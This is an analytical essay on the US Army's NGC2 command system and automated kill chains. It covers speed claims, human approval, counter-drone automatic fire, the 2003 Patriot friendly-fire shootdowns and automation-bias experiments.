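The computation is now six times as fast, but the mission is only 9 per cent shorter, because the 50 seconds saved are a small part of 540. A company could truthfully advertise this change as "six times faster", though the gun crew would barely notice it. Even an instant computation would save just 11 per cent. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more than the time that part took, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

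The last two steps (aiming, loading and the shell's flight) take 120 seconds together, so the mission would still last two minutes even if everything before them happened instantly. "Seconds" could describe only the part of the chain that ends when the order reaches the gun. Lockheed may have meant that part, and measuring it would be reasonable if the company had said so.

Human approval was the longest step from the start, and its share of the total time rose to over half as the other steps shrank. It is also the easiest step to shorten, because that would take only an instruction to decide faster and no new equipment. Halving its 180 seconds would save 90, nearly twice as much as the new computation saved. Colonel Charles Brown, who commanded the division's artillery, said of Ivy Sting 1 that "every second that we can shave off the kill chain reduces risk". That is true for his gun crews,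 but if every second counts the same, the approver's time is the obvious next thing to cut.

The Army could save time elsewhere before shortening the approval. If the software computed the aim before the approval, the crew could aim and load while the approver was deciding. This would cut 90 seconds from the original nine minutes and leave the approver her full three minutes. The drawbacks are that a gun already aimed at one target is not free for another, and that a crew waiting with a loaded howitzer also puts some pressure on the approver.

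Much of the time an approval takes may also be spent waiting for facts. At Ivy Sting 4, the 4th Division tried a tool that shows the flight paths of all its aircraft on a single display, where staff had previously managed the airspace by hand. An officer who can see in five seconds that a helicopter is in the way, instead of spending a minute on the phone to find out, can decide sooner without giving the decision less thought. A published time for the approval step would need to separate the waiting from the thinking, and no figure from these trials does.

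### The typist and the second reader

Soldiers in Hawaii gave a different argument for the new links. Sergeant Major Kenneth Alexander, of the 25th Division's artillery, said that sending data from machine to machine was "taking out the element of human error", because soldiers could concentrate on decisions instead of typing. His commander, Colonel Daniel Von Benken, agreed that the manual steps in existing systems could introduce mistakes. Both spoke to Bailey for *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (2026), another Army article.

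Alexander is surely right about typing errors, but the link that prevents them also removes a second reader. The person who retypes a coordinate may notice that it lies in a village or behind friendly lines.

Whether replacing typists with a machine link is safer depends on how many mistakes the typists make, how many the observers make, and what share of both the people handling the messages catch. Suppose that in 1,000 fire missions, typists would enter 20 wrong coordinates and observers would report 10 wrong targets. If the people handling the messages catch half of these mistakes, 15 of the 30 get through. A machine link with no second reader makes no typing mistakes but passes on all 10 of the observers' mistakes, so it is safer. If observers made 20 mistakes, both methods would let 20 through.

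If typists make *t* mistakes, observers make *s*, and readers catch a fraction *c* of both kinds, the machine link lets through fewer mistakes when *s* < *t*(1 − *c*)/*c*. If tired clerks catch only one mistake in ten, for example, the machine link does better as long as observers make fewer than nine times as many mistakes as typists. The Army has not published any of the three numbers, although an exercise with observers, clerks and known targets would be a good place to collect them.

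The Army can automate the transfer and still keep the second reader, because reading a mission doesn't require retyping it. At a later exercise in Colorado, a fire support officer sent each mission to the guns and could watch it from start to finish. It matters what authority such officers still have. Von Benken spoke of keeping a human in the loop for "the critical decision to call for fires", which comes near the start of the chain. Nicole Drago, a fire control officer in the 4th Division, told Chomsky that her team would be able to test an "autonomous sensor-to-shooter offensive digital kill chain" that July. She may have meant only that data would flow without retyping. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who ran the acquisition of NGC2, said AI would remain a decision aid and commanders would make the final judgements.

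### A whole division in the desert

In May 2026 the 4th Division took NGC2 into Ivy Mass, an exercise across two training areas in Colorado. It used more than 160 rugged computers, 2,500 other devices and 40 applications, according to Ceder's *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), and a team playing the enemy attacked the network by hacking and jamming. One goal was to reduce "the average sensor-to-decision cycle time". This measure is clearer than either company's because it is an average time with a start and an end point. But the Army's account of the exercise, Bailey and Walker's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026), gives no result for it.

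The final test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, brought about 10,000 soldiers to Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert for ten days in July. Afterwards the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale". According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the system had been shown to shorten the digital kill chain, letting soldiers deal with more targets in less time. The announcement gave no figure for either. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest "wins".

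Reporters at Fort Irwin described equipment overheating and soldiers cooling antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers found the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications useful. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). A new set of drones was not connected to NGC2, so somebody presumably had to relay what they saw.

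These faults affect the speed claims because an average is too low if it excludes missions that stalled. If a chain takes 60 seconds when it works, but one mission in ten stalls for 20 minutes, the true average is almost three minutes. Soldiers at Capstone 6 were also firing blanks, so the fighting there could not show whether shells fired through a faster chain would still land on target.

### Who has checked the figures

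GAO, the outside body best placed to check the speed claims, published an audit in August 2026 that covered costs and schedules but reported no kill-chain times. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had no detailed schedule showing which units would get it after 2027 and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The equipment for the 4th Division alone cost over $1 billion. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations. It replied that a schedule now existed and that officials were validating a cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026).

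The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reviews major systems each year. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on the Army's older command-post software but none on NGC2. The omission is understandable because the fiscal year ended 12 days after Ivy Sting 1.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command watched more than ten of the trials. GAO summarises one of the command's reports, on the Ivy Sting of January and February 2026, in which evaluators found the radios and links resilient and effective, though "not stressed to the fullest capacity". Christopher Nelson, an officer at the command, said that it remained independent and its reports were not "all sunshine and roses". The Army has not published the reports, which may contain the missing times.

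Nelson told a conference that "evaluating AI is tough" and that his command had never evaluated a true data layer because the Army had never owned one. He also said that testers used to arrive with red pens, clipboards and stopwatches, and that this way of working was dead, according to AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*. Evaluators now work beside the developers and report faults as they find them, which probably gets the faults fixed sooner. A stopwatch is still the right instrument for testing a claim about speed, though. Evaluators can time a fire mission and count the wrong targets without difficulty, even though an AI model's advice is hard to judge.

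The defence act for fiscal year 2026 holds back half of NGC2's funding until the Army gives Congress details of its plans for buying, testing and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

### The security memo

On 5 September 2025, nine days before Ivy Sting 1 began, an Army official warned that the NGC2 prototype was not secure. Gabriele Chiulli, who was responsible for authorising it in the office of the Army's chief technology officer, wrote that the Army should treat NGC2 as "very high risk" and that an enemy was likely to gain lasting access to it without anyone noticing.

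According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The system also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, reports that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

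Faults like these put secrets at risk in an ordinary office network, and in a kill chain they might also affect what the guns hit. If an intruder could change a coordinate, the link would pass on the altered one, and without a log an investigator would struggle to find out who had changed it. A second reader would be some protection, at least when the altered target made no sense.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, which supplied the software for managing targets, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for ranking and reducing weaknesses. In October, Taylor told Army Times that the Army had "rapidly burned down those risks to an acceptable level" after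 Ivy Sting 1.

Anduril's reply is plausible, because the prototype was only about seven weeks old when Chiulli wrote the memo, and early reviews are meant to find such faults. But Taylor's timing suggests that crews may have fired live shells while some of the faults were still unfixed.

By July 2026 the Army had changed how it handled other companies' software. Officials told Axios that every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the system, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. These measures address Chiulli's complaint about unchecked applications fairly well. The officials did not tell Axios whether users could now see only what their clearance allowed.

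Security measures can also cause delays. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders had the vendors replace the passwords with a single login. And if the system isolates an application that a fire mission depends on, the mission stops until someone finds another way to relay it.

### From two divisions to the Pacific

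The Army bought more of NGC2 before timings were published. In September 2026 III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace its older network with the basic layers of NGC2, according to Lawrence's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). On 30 September the Army awarded Anduril $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands forces across the Pacific. The contract could reach $1.8 billion over five years if the Army exercises every option. Two weeks later the Army announced another $93.6 million for nine companies to write applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

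I Corps will be a harder test than Fort Carson. Its units may be thousands of miles apart and connected by intermittent links, as Anduril acknowledged when it announced the contract. If the link to the approver failed for ten minutes, the three-minute approval in the invented mission would take thirteen, and faster computation could not make up the lost time. Commanders would have to decide beforehand whether a gun cut off from its approver should hold fire or whether someone closer to it may decide instead.

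## Shooting down drones: when a person may be too slow

Soldiers under attack from drones may not have even a minute to resolve doubts about a target, whereas an army hunting a missile launcher can usually take a few. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count from the war with Iran. By the end of August, more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment. Defence against such attacks is the strongest argument for letting software run a whole kill chain, including the decision to fire.

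### Fifty seconds

A drone flying at 40 metres a second arrives 50 seconds after radar detects it 2 kilometres away. If thirty come at once and one operator must approve every shot, she has about 1.7 seconds for each.

Even that is generous, because she can't use all 50 seconds. Suppose the software needs 5 seconds to establish a steady track and an interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the drone. The crew also wants to hit it at least 200 metres away, which costs another 5 seconds. That leaves 25 seconds for deciding. With the same invented allowances, the distance at which the radar detects the drones makes a large difference:

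| Detected at | Time to arrival | Left for deciding | For each of thirty drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 25 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| 2 km | 50 s | 25 s | 0.8 s |
| 4 km | 100 s | 75 s | 2.5 s |

These are realistic distances for a cheap sensor. Brigadier General Matt Ross runs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. As an example of what his staff might look for, he described a radar that detects small drones between one and four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000 (Vincent, 2026, *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*).

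Deciding also uses up time that the crew could spend on a second shot. Suppose each interceptor hits nine times in ten. With one shot at each of thirty drones, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4 per cent. If the crew can fire again at every drone it missed, and the misses are independent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. Software that fires at once leaves time for that second shot, but an operator who takes the full 25 seconds does not. The seconds saved therefore decide whether drones get through, which is a much better argument for automatic fire than speed in general.

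An army can also gain time by buying sensors with a longer range or adding operators. Ten operators would have about 8 seconds for each drone. One operator could also approve the whole group with a single click, which gives her all 25 seconds for one decision. That works well if all thirty drones are hostile, but if one is a friendly drone on its way home, she also approves shooting it down.

If the operator is on the loop instead, she no longer has to approve each shot, but she would still have to examine thirty drones in 25 seconds to veto the one shot that shouldn't happen. She doesn't have time for that, so in practice she can only stop all the shots or allow them all.

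### Four out of four

In November 2025 Anduril announced that the US Army had chosen Lattice to control fire against drones in a programme called Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver. The company said the system would let one operator manage several threats at once, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025). Anduril did not disclose the price or length of the deal, Munoz noted in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*.

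The announcement drew on a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test range in Arizona. By Anduril's account, Lattice connected a "previously undisclosed" sensor and weapon within hours, then made four live-fire intercepts in four attempts. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in a statement carried by the UK Defence Journal that "we can't wait a year" to add a new sensor or effector. Drone makers change their designs quickly, so a defence that takes a year to add a sensor will usually be out of date.

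The four intercepts show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true hit rate exceeds about 47 per cent. If every shot has the same chance *p* of hitting, the chance of four hits in a row is *p*⁴, so a system that hits only half the time would still manage it once in sixteen trials. The 47 per cent bound comes from setting *p*⁴ equal to 0.05, which gives *p* = 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. Fifteen hits out of fifteen would raise the bound to 82 per cent, and 59 in a row would raise it to 95 per cent.

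The calculation also assumes that later shots resemble the ones in the trial. In its announcement, Anduril did not state how fast the targets flew, how many flew at once, or whether anyone jammed the sensors. If the four drones came one at a time on a clear day, the 47 per cent applies only to those conditions.

Four intercepts also cannot show how often the system would fire at the wrong thing. To measure that, testers would have to fly friendly and civilian aircraft past the sensors, with the weapons unloaded, and count how many the software would have attacked. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software wrongly attacks fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 passes without an error.

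### A month in the desert

Ross's task force also picked Lattice as its command software for counter-drone work. The $87 million order was the first under the Army's enterprise agreement with Anduril, according to COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. In a statement published by Joint Base San Antonio, Colonel Tony Lindh, who handles the task force's purchasing, said Lattice would provide "common air domain awareness". This means different services and agencies would see the same map of the sky.

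The software got a larger trial in September 2026 at Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long exercise run by US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. Companies brought drones that intercept other drones, shotgun-based weapons, and sensors to Yuma. At least 20 vendors took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept a drone, according to *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026).

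For the first time, the testers ran Lattice themselves, and every company had to feed its sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into it. Robert Fletcher, who leads the range's sensor team, said the goal was for the military to be able to buy any counter-drone product, plug it in and move it elsewhere. A common connection makes products easier to compare, but it also makes rivals' interceptors depend on software from Anduril, which sells interceptors too. When a shot misses, evaluators need to know whether the interceptor failed or received a bad track.

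Public accounts of the exercise omit who approved each shot, how many shots missed and what broke. Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Hicks said only that companies could learn "what is going right and what is going wrong" and fix problems quickly. Ross's staff were still processing the scores afterwards, using AI agents to sort the data, and planned to share the scores with the services and other federal agencies. He told Vincent that common test standards, published earlier in the year, now allow fair comparisons between products tested at different times. Officials who are allowed to see the scores could therefore use them to answer the questions that four intercepts leave open.

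Military leaders did release one set of figures, for the border with Mexico over the same month. *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG* (Emery, 2026) reports 378 detections, 75 drones turned back, 12 engagements and one drone captured. These figures appear to describe real operations rather than the tests. Only about one detection in 32 led to an engagement, and 12 engagements in a month is a far slower pace than thirty drones in a minute, so a person has time to decide in most cases on that border.

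The desert also made the tests easier. Brigadier General Jason Rueschhoff, Northern Command's director of operations, pointed out that the range had few buildings or radars to cause interference. The next Falcon Peak will take place in a city, where he expects collateral damage to be the main concern (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*).

### Why defence looks like the easier case

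For decades, navies have let ships fire automatically at incoming missiles, and the Pentagon's autonomy directive exempts some defensive systems from its senior review. There are good reasons to treat defence more leniently than attack. An incoming missile or drone has nobody aboard. Its path towards the defenders is evidence of hostile intent, which a parked truck doesn't provide. The weapon guards a small area that its crew knows well. Delay is also more dangerous in defence, because people may die within seconds, while an attacker who waits usually loses only an opportunity.

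These reasons all depend on what else is in the sky. They are strong for a warship in open water during a war. They are weaker near allied aircraft, as Patriot missile crews found in 2003, and weaker still over a country where many hobbyists fly drones. More than a million drones were registered in the United States at the end of 2024, and Newsweek reports that most of their flights are legal.

An automatic setting that is sensible at a base near a front line would be reckless at a base in Texas, where far fewer of the passing drones are hostile. Suppose 1,000 drones pass the Texas base in a month, one of them is hostile, and software labels 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It will probably flag the hostile drone, but it will also flag about ten harmless ones. If it fires at everything it flags, ten of its eleven targets will be harmless. Now suppose 900 of the 1,000 drones passing the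 base near the front line are hostile. The same software would flag about 891 hostile drones and one harmless one.

Bryan Stevens, an FBI official, described the same divide at a conference in August 2026. He said drones are "a warfighting problem in the Middle East" and a law enforcement matter in New Jersey, though the aircraft are sometimes identical (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*).

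### A friendly drone and a closed airport

Defenders can mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. In late February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Customs and Border Protection acknowledged the shot in a joint statement, calling the drone "seemingly threatening". Officially notified members of Congress said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). In April Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) also described it as a mistaken shot at the border agency's drone.

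These reports contain no sign that software fired the laser, so people probably made this mistake on their own. Better data links might have prevented it. If the border agency's drone had been sending its position to the soldiers' screen, they would have known whose it was. A shared map of the kind Lindh wants could show that position. But software with authority to fire could have made the same mistake sooner if it didn't have the drone's position.

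Two weeks earlier, Customs and Border Protection had fired a laser near El Paso. The FAA then closed the city's airport and the airspace around it for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights. An unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public said that the agency had shot down a party balloon, but the Associated Press reported that the laser hit nothing. Either way, the closure shows that even a shot that harms nobody can disrupt a city when those firing have not agreed on rules with those who manage the airspace.

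Officials have since tried to settle those rules in advance. The FAA (2026) announced that it and the Pentagon had completed a safety assessment in April, which found that with proper controls the laser does "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". Their agreement lets crews use counter-drone weapons under defined conditions without seeking new approval, which should reduce emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). A task force spokesperson declined to give DefenseScoop (2026) a copy of the agreement, so outsiders can't check the conditions. By early September a laser in the Rio Grande Valley had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, and officials said they coordinated regularly with the FAA, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026).

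### Wreckage and decoys

A successful shot can still hurt someone on the ground. A drone hit 100 metres up takes about 4.5 seconds to fall. At 40 metres a second, it could travel another 180 metres in that time, ignoring air resistance. The crew that insisted on hitting drones 200 metres out might therefore see wreckage, possibly with a live warhead, land 20 metres away. Bullets that miss can also hurt people when they come down. A good operator might wait two seconds for a drone to clear a school, but software would need a rule telling it to wait.

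Decoys exploit a defence that fires at everything. Suppose an attacker sends 10 armed drones among 20 cheap decoys, and the base has 15 interceptors. If the software can't tell them apart and every interceptor hits, it will destroy 5 armed drones on average and let the other 5 through, with no interceptors left for a second wave. An operator with less than a second for each drone would do no better. The base needs a sensor that can distinguish a decoy from an armed drone, or ammunition cheap enough to fire at both, rather than a faster rate of fire.

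The case for automatic fire therefore holds only when many fast drones attack at once, in airspace that the defenders know to be empty of friendly forces and civilians. A commander could keep a person in the loop for one or two drones and switch to automatic fire only when an attack exceeds what the operators can handle. She would still have to judge beforehand which airspace is clear enough, and an attacker could try to trigger the switch with decoys.

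### The months before the fifty seconds

Getting permission to buy and use a counter-drone weapon can take far longer than deciding to fire it. Hegseth tried to shorten this wait in a memo of 28 September 2026, and issued a corrected version on 5 November. The memo requires officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Ross's task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The main correction is that legal reviews now go through the task force's own legal adviser.

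The September version, described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), also addressed slow safety reviews and delays in assigning radio frequencies. It ordered a single approval process, taking days or weeks instead of months, for software that has already passed its tests. Much of this is sensible, because a base that waits a year for a radio frequency has no defence in the meantime, and paperwork delays don't improve anyone's judgement.

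Neither version lets a machine decide whether to fire. But the more a weapon does on its own in its last 25 seconds, the more its safety depends on these earlier reviews, where someone can still ask about airliners, friendly drones and falling wreckage. The FAA keeps some of that role. IANS's *USA expand counter-drone cooperation* (2026) reported that, under an agreement five federal departments announced on 9 November, the FAA will assess new counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace around them. Inside the Pentagon, a reviewer who asks for another month of tests now creates a record of risk, which gives her a reason to stop asking unless someone records mistaken shots just as carefully.

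## The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003: what happens when people stop checking

The best-documented mistaken shots by a largely automatic weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its software classifies what the radar detects. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

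### One minute near Ali Al Salem

At about 2:45 a.m. local time, the Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them.

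The Patriot software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it started to descend. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed, and the missile instantly killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

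The Tornado's transponder had a fault. It had passed a test on the ground, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The Board thought the power supply had probably failed, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The crew could follow a procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew it wasn't working.

Someone outside the battery might have caught the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board believed that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. But a transponder without power would probably not have replied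 in Mode 1 either, so the poor link to headquarters looks like the more serious problem.

US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British Board agreed on both points but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the Army used it. Repairing one aircraft's transponder would not have protected the next aircraft whose transponder was broken.

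### The order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The software could still select a target, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

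On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries only to prepare, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." They were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

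The battery had fired a PAC-3, an interceptor that uses its own seeker at the end of its flight and destroys a target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and it found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had shot at an aircraft. In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the later account, the mistake came before the aircraft was involved, so an IFF query to the false track could not have identified the F/A-18.

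Nobody in this account decided to fire. The commanders had added a safeguard without changing the system's mode, so an order to prepare had the effect of an order to shoot. An outsider might still say that there was a human in the loop, because a person did act between the false track and the launch.

### Evidence that counts twice

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol and received no IFF reply. The missing reply added no evidence beyond the symbol, because the software had already used it as one of its criteria for assigning the symbol. Nor could the crew use it to distinguish a missile, which has no transponder, from an aircraft whose transponder had failed.

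A shared map like Lattice's can produce the same false agreement, because one operator's label appears at every site. An officer who calls two other bases will hear "hostile" both times, though the people there have seen only the first operator's label. She would learn more from one camera operator who had not seen it.

A symbol can also hide doubt, as it could with the launcher's score of 87%. A person who sees "anti-radiation missile" then starts by asking what to do about a missile, when it would be more useful to check whether there is one.

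### A second opinion and a copy

Suppose a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. The software flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. On average, that produces 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alerts here are false. As at the imagined base in Texas, false alerts outnumber true ones because nearly everything in the sky is harmless.

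In the next example, a person checks each alert against separate evidence, such as a flight schedule or a camera. She approves 95 per cent of the true alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones. The table compares her with people who partly or entirely copy the software's output.

| Who checks the alerts | True alerts approved | False alerts approved | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
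| Someone with separate evidence | 9.0 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Someone who copies half the time | 9.3 | 10.9 | 54% |
| Someone who always copies | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

Before any alert, the odds that a track is hostile are 10 to 990. Hostile tracks are 47.5 times as likely as other tracks to trigger an alert (0.95/0.02), so an alert raises the odds to about 0.48 to 1. If the independent check also finds the track hostile, the odds are multiplied by 9.5 (0.95/0.10), to about 4.6 to 1. Someone who copies the software approves true and false alerts equally often, so her approval doesn't change the odds.

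The multiplication works only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the software's. If a broken transponder misleads both, the second factor shrinks towards 1. An independent checker also rejects some real threats. In this example, for every 2,000 tracks, the software misses one real threat and the person wrongly rejects nearly one more, so together they let through about one attacker in ten.

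The proportions over Iraq were far more lopsided. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, about 0.005 per cent of flights but 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements. The rate per flight is only a rough guide, since some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be expected to happen eventually.

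The Board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough for a fix. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would help because an aircraft's position in one is evidence that doesn't depend on its transponder.

Some of the Board's other findings support the case for machine-to-machine links. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes lacked the links needed to routinely share and match their tracks, though people tended to assume they did so, and a battery could be "very much alone". Command software of the kind now on sale might have given the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado the wider picture they lacked. It would have provided an independent check only if another sensor or a person with the flight plan had contributed information,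 and would have been less useful if it had simply returned the battery's own label for the aircraft.

### Crews who learned to trust the screen

The British Board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not concentrate on the missiles Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. In Hawley's view, the crews in both incidents did what they had learned to do.

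According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, units used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complicated for people to direct step by step. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident after the war, and it then reduced the crews' training and experience.

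Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without success. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) contains a later version. By Hawley's own account, one of the Army's investigators told him after the 2003 deaths that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The Army's board of inquiry reached a similar judgement, criticising "blind faith in technology" and training that stressed rote drills over critical thinking.

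Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has spent a shift watching must work out what is happening before she can judge whether the software is wrong, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to do both.

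Operators who mostly watch also lose skill over months and years, because they get less practice at controlling engagements themselves. Hawley compares them with airline pilots who rely too much on autopilots. Yet operators need to know more than before, because overruling software requires some understanding of how it reaches its answers. Simulators can provide practice, but instructors find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which people need to step in. The Army made the problem worse by moving soldiers to new jobs before they became expert. Hawley estimates that reaching even a solid working standard takes several years of full-time practice.

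He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, whatever the policy requires. His conclusion also weakens the reassurance that modern command software can run most engagements while people handle the difficult ones, because people learn to recognise a difficult case partly by working through ordinary ones.

The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It would have prevented the accidental launch on 2 April, but preventing a mistaken shot also requires the operator to have a reason to refuse. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 in training and teach trainees to question the software's labels. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that training had not become much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

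### What experiments find

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley's laboratory named it as a main cause of the 2003 losses, but two accidents are too few to show how common it is. Experimenters can measure that by deliberately giving people wrong advice and seeing how often they accept it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some used only the instruments, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted the aid. Trained crews might do better than students, but the Patriot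 crews in 2003 had also learned to trust their system.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied something closer to a decision in a kill chain. Participants briefly saw images of supposed enemies and civilians, identified one of them and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50, about the level of chance. Their deference is easier to understand given that they had little more than a brief memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, but an operator with a symbol on a screen and a minute to decide may not have much more.

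Whether people defer also depends on what they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI, described to them as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also mattered.

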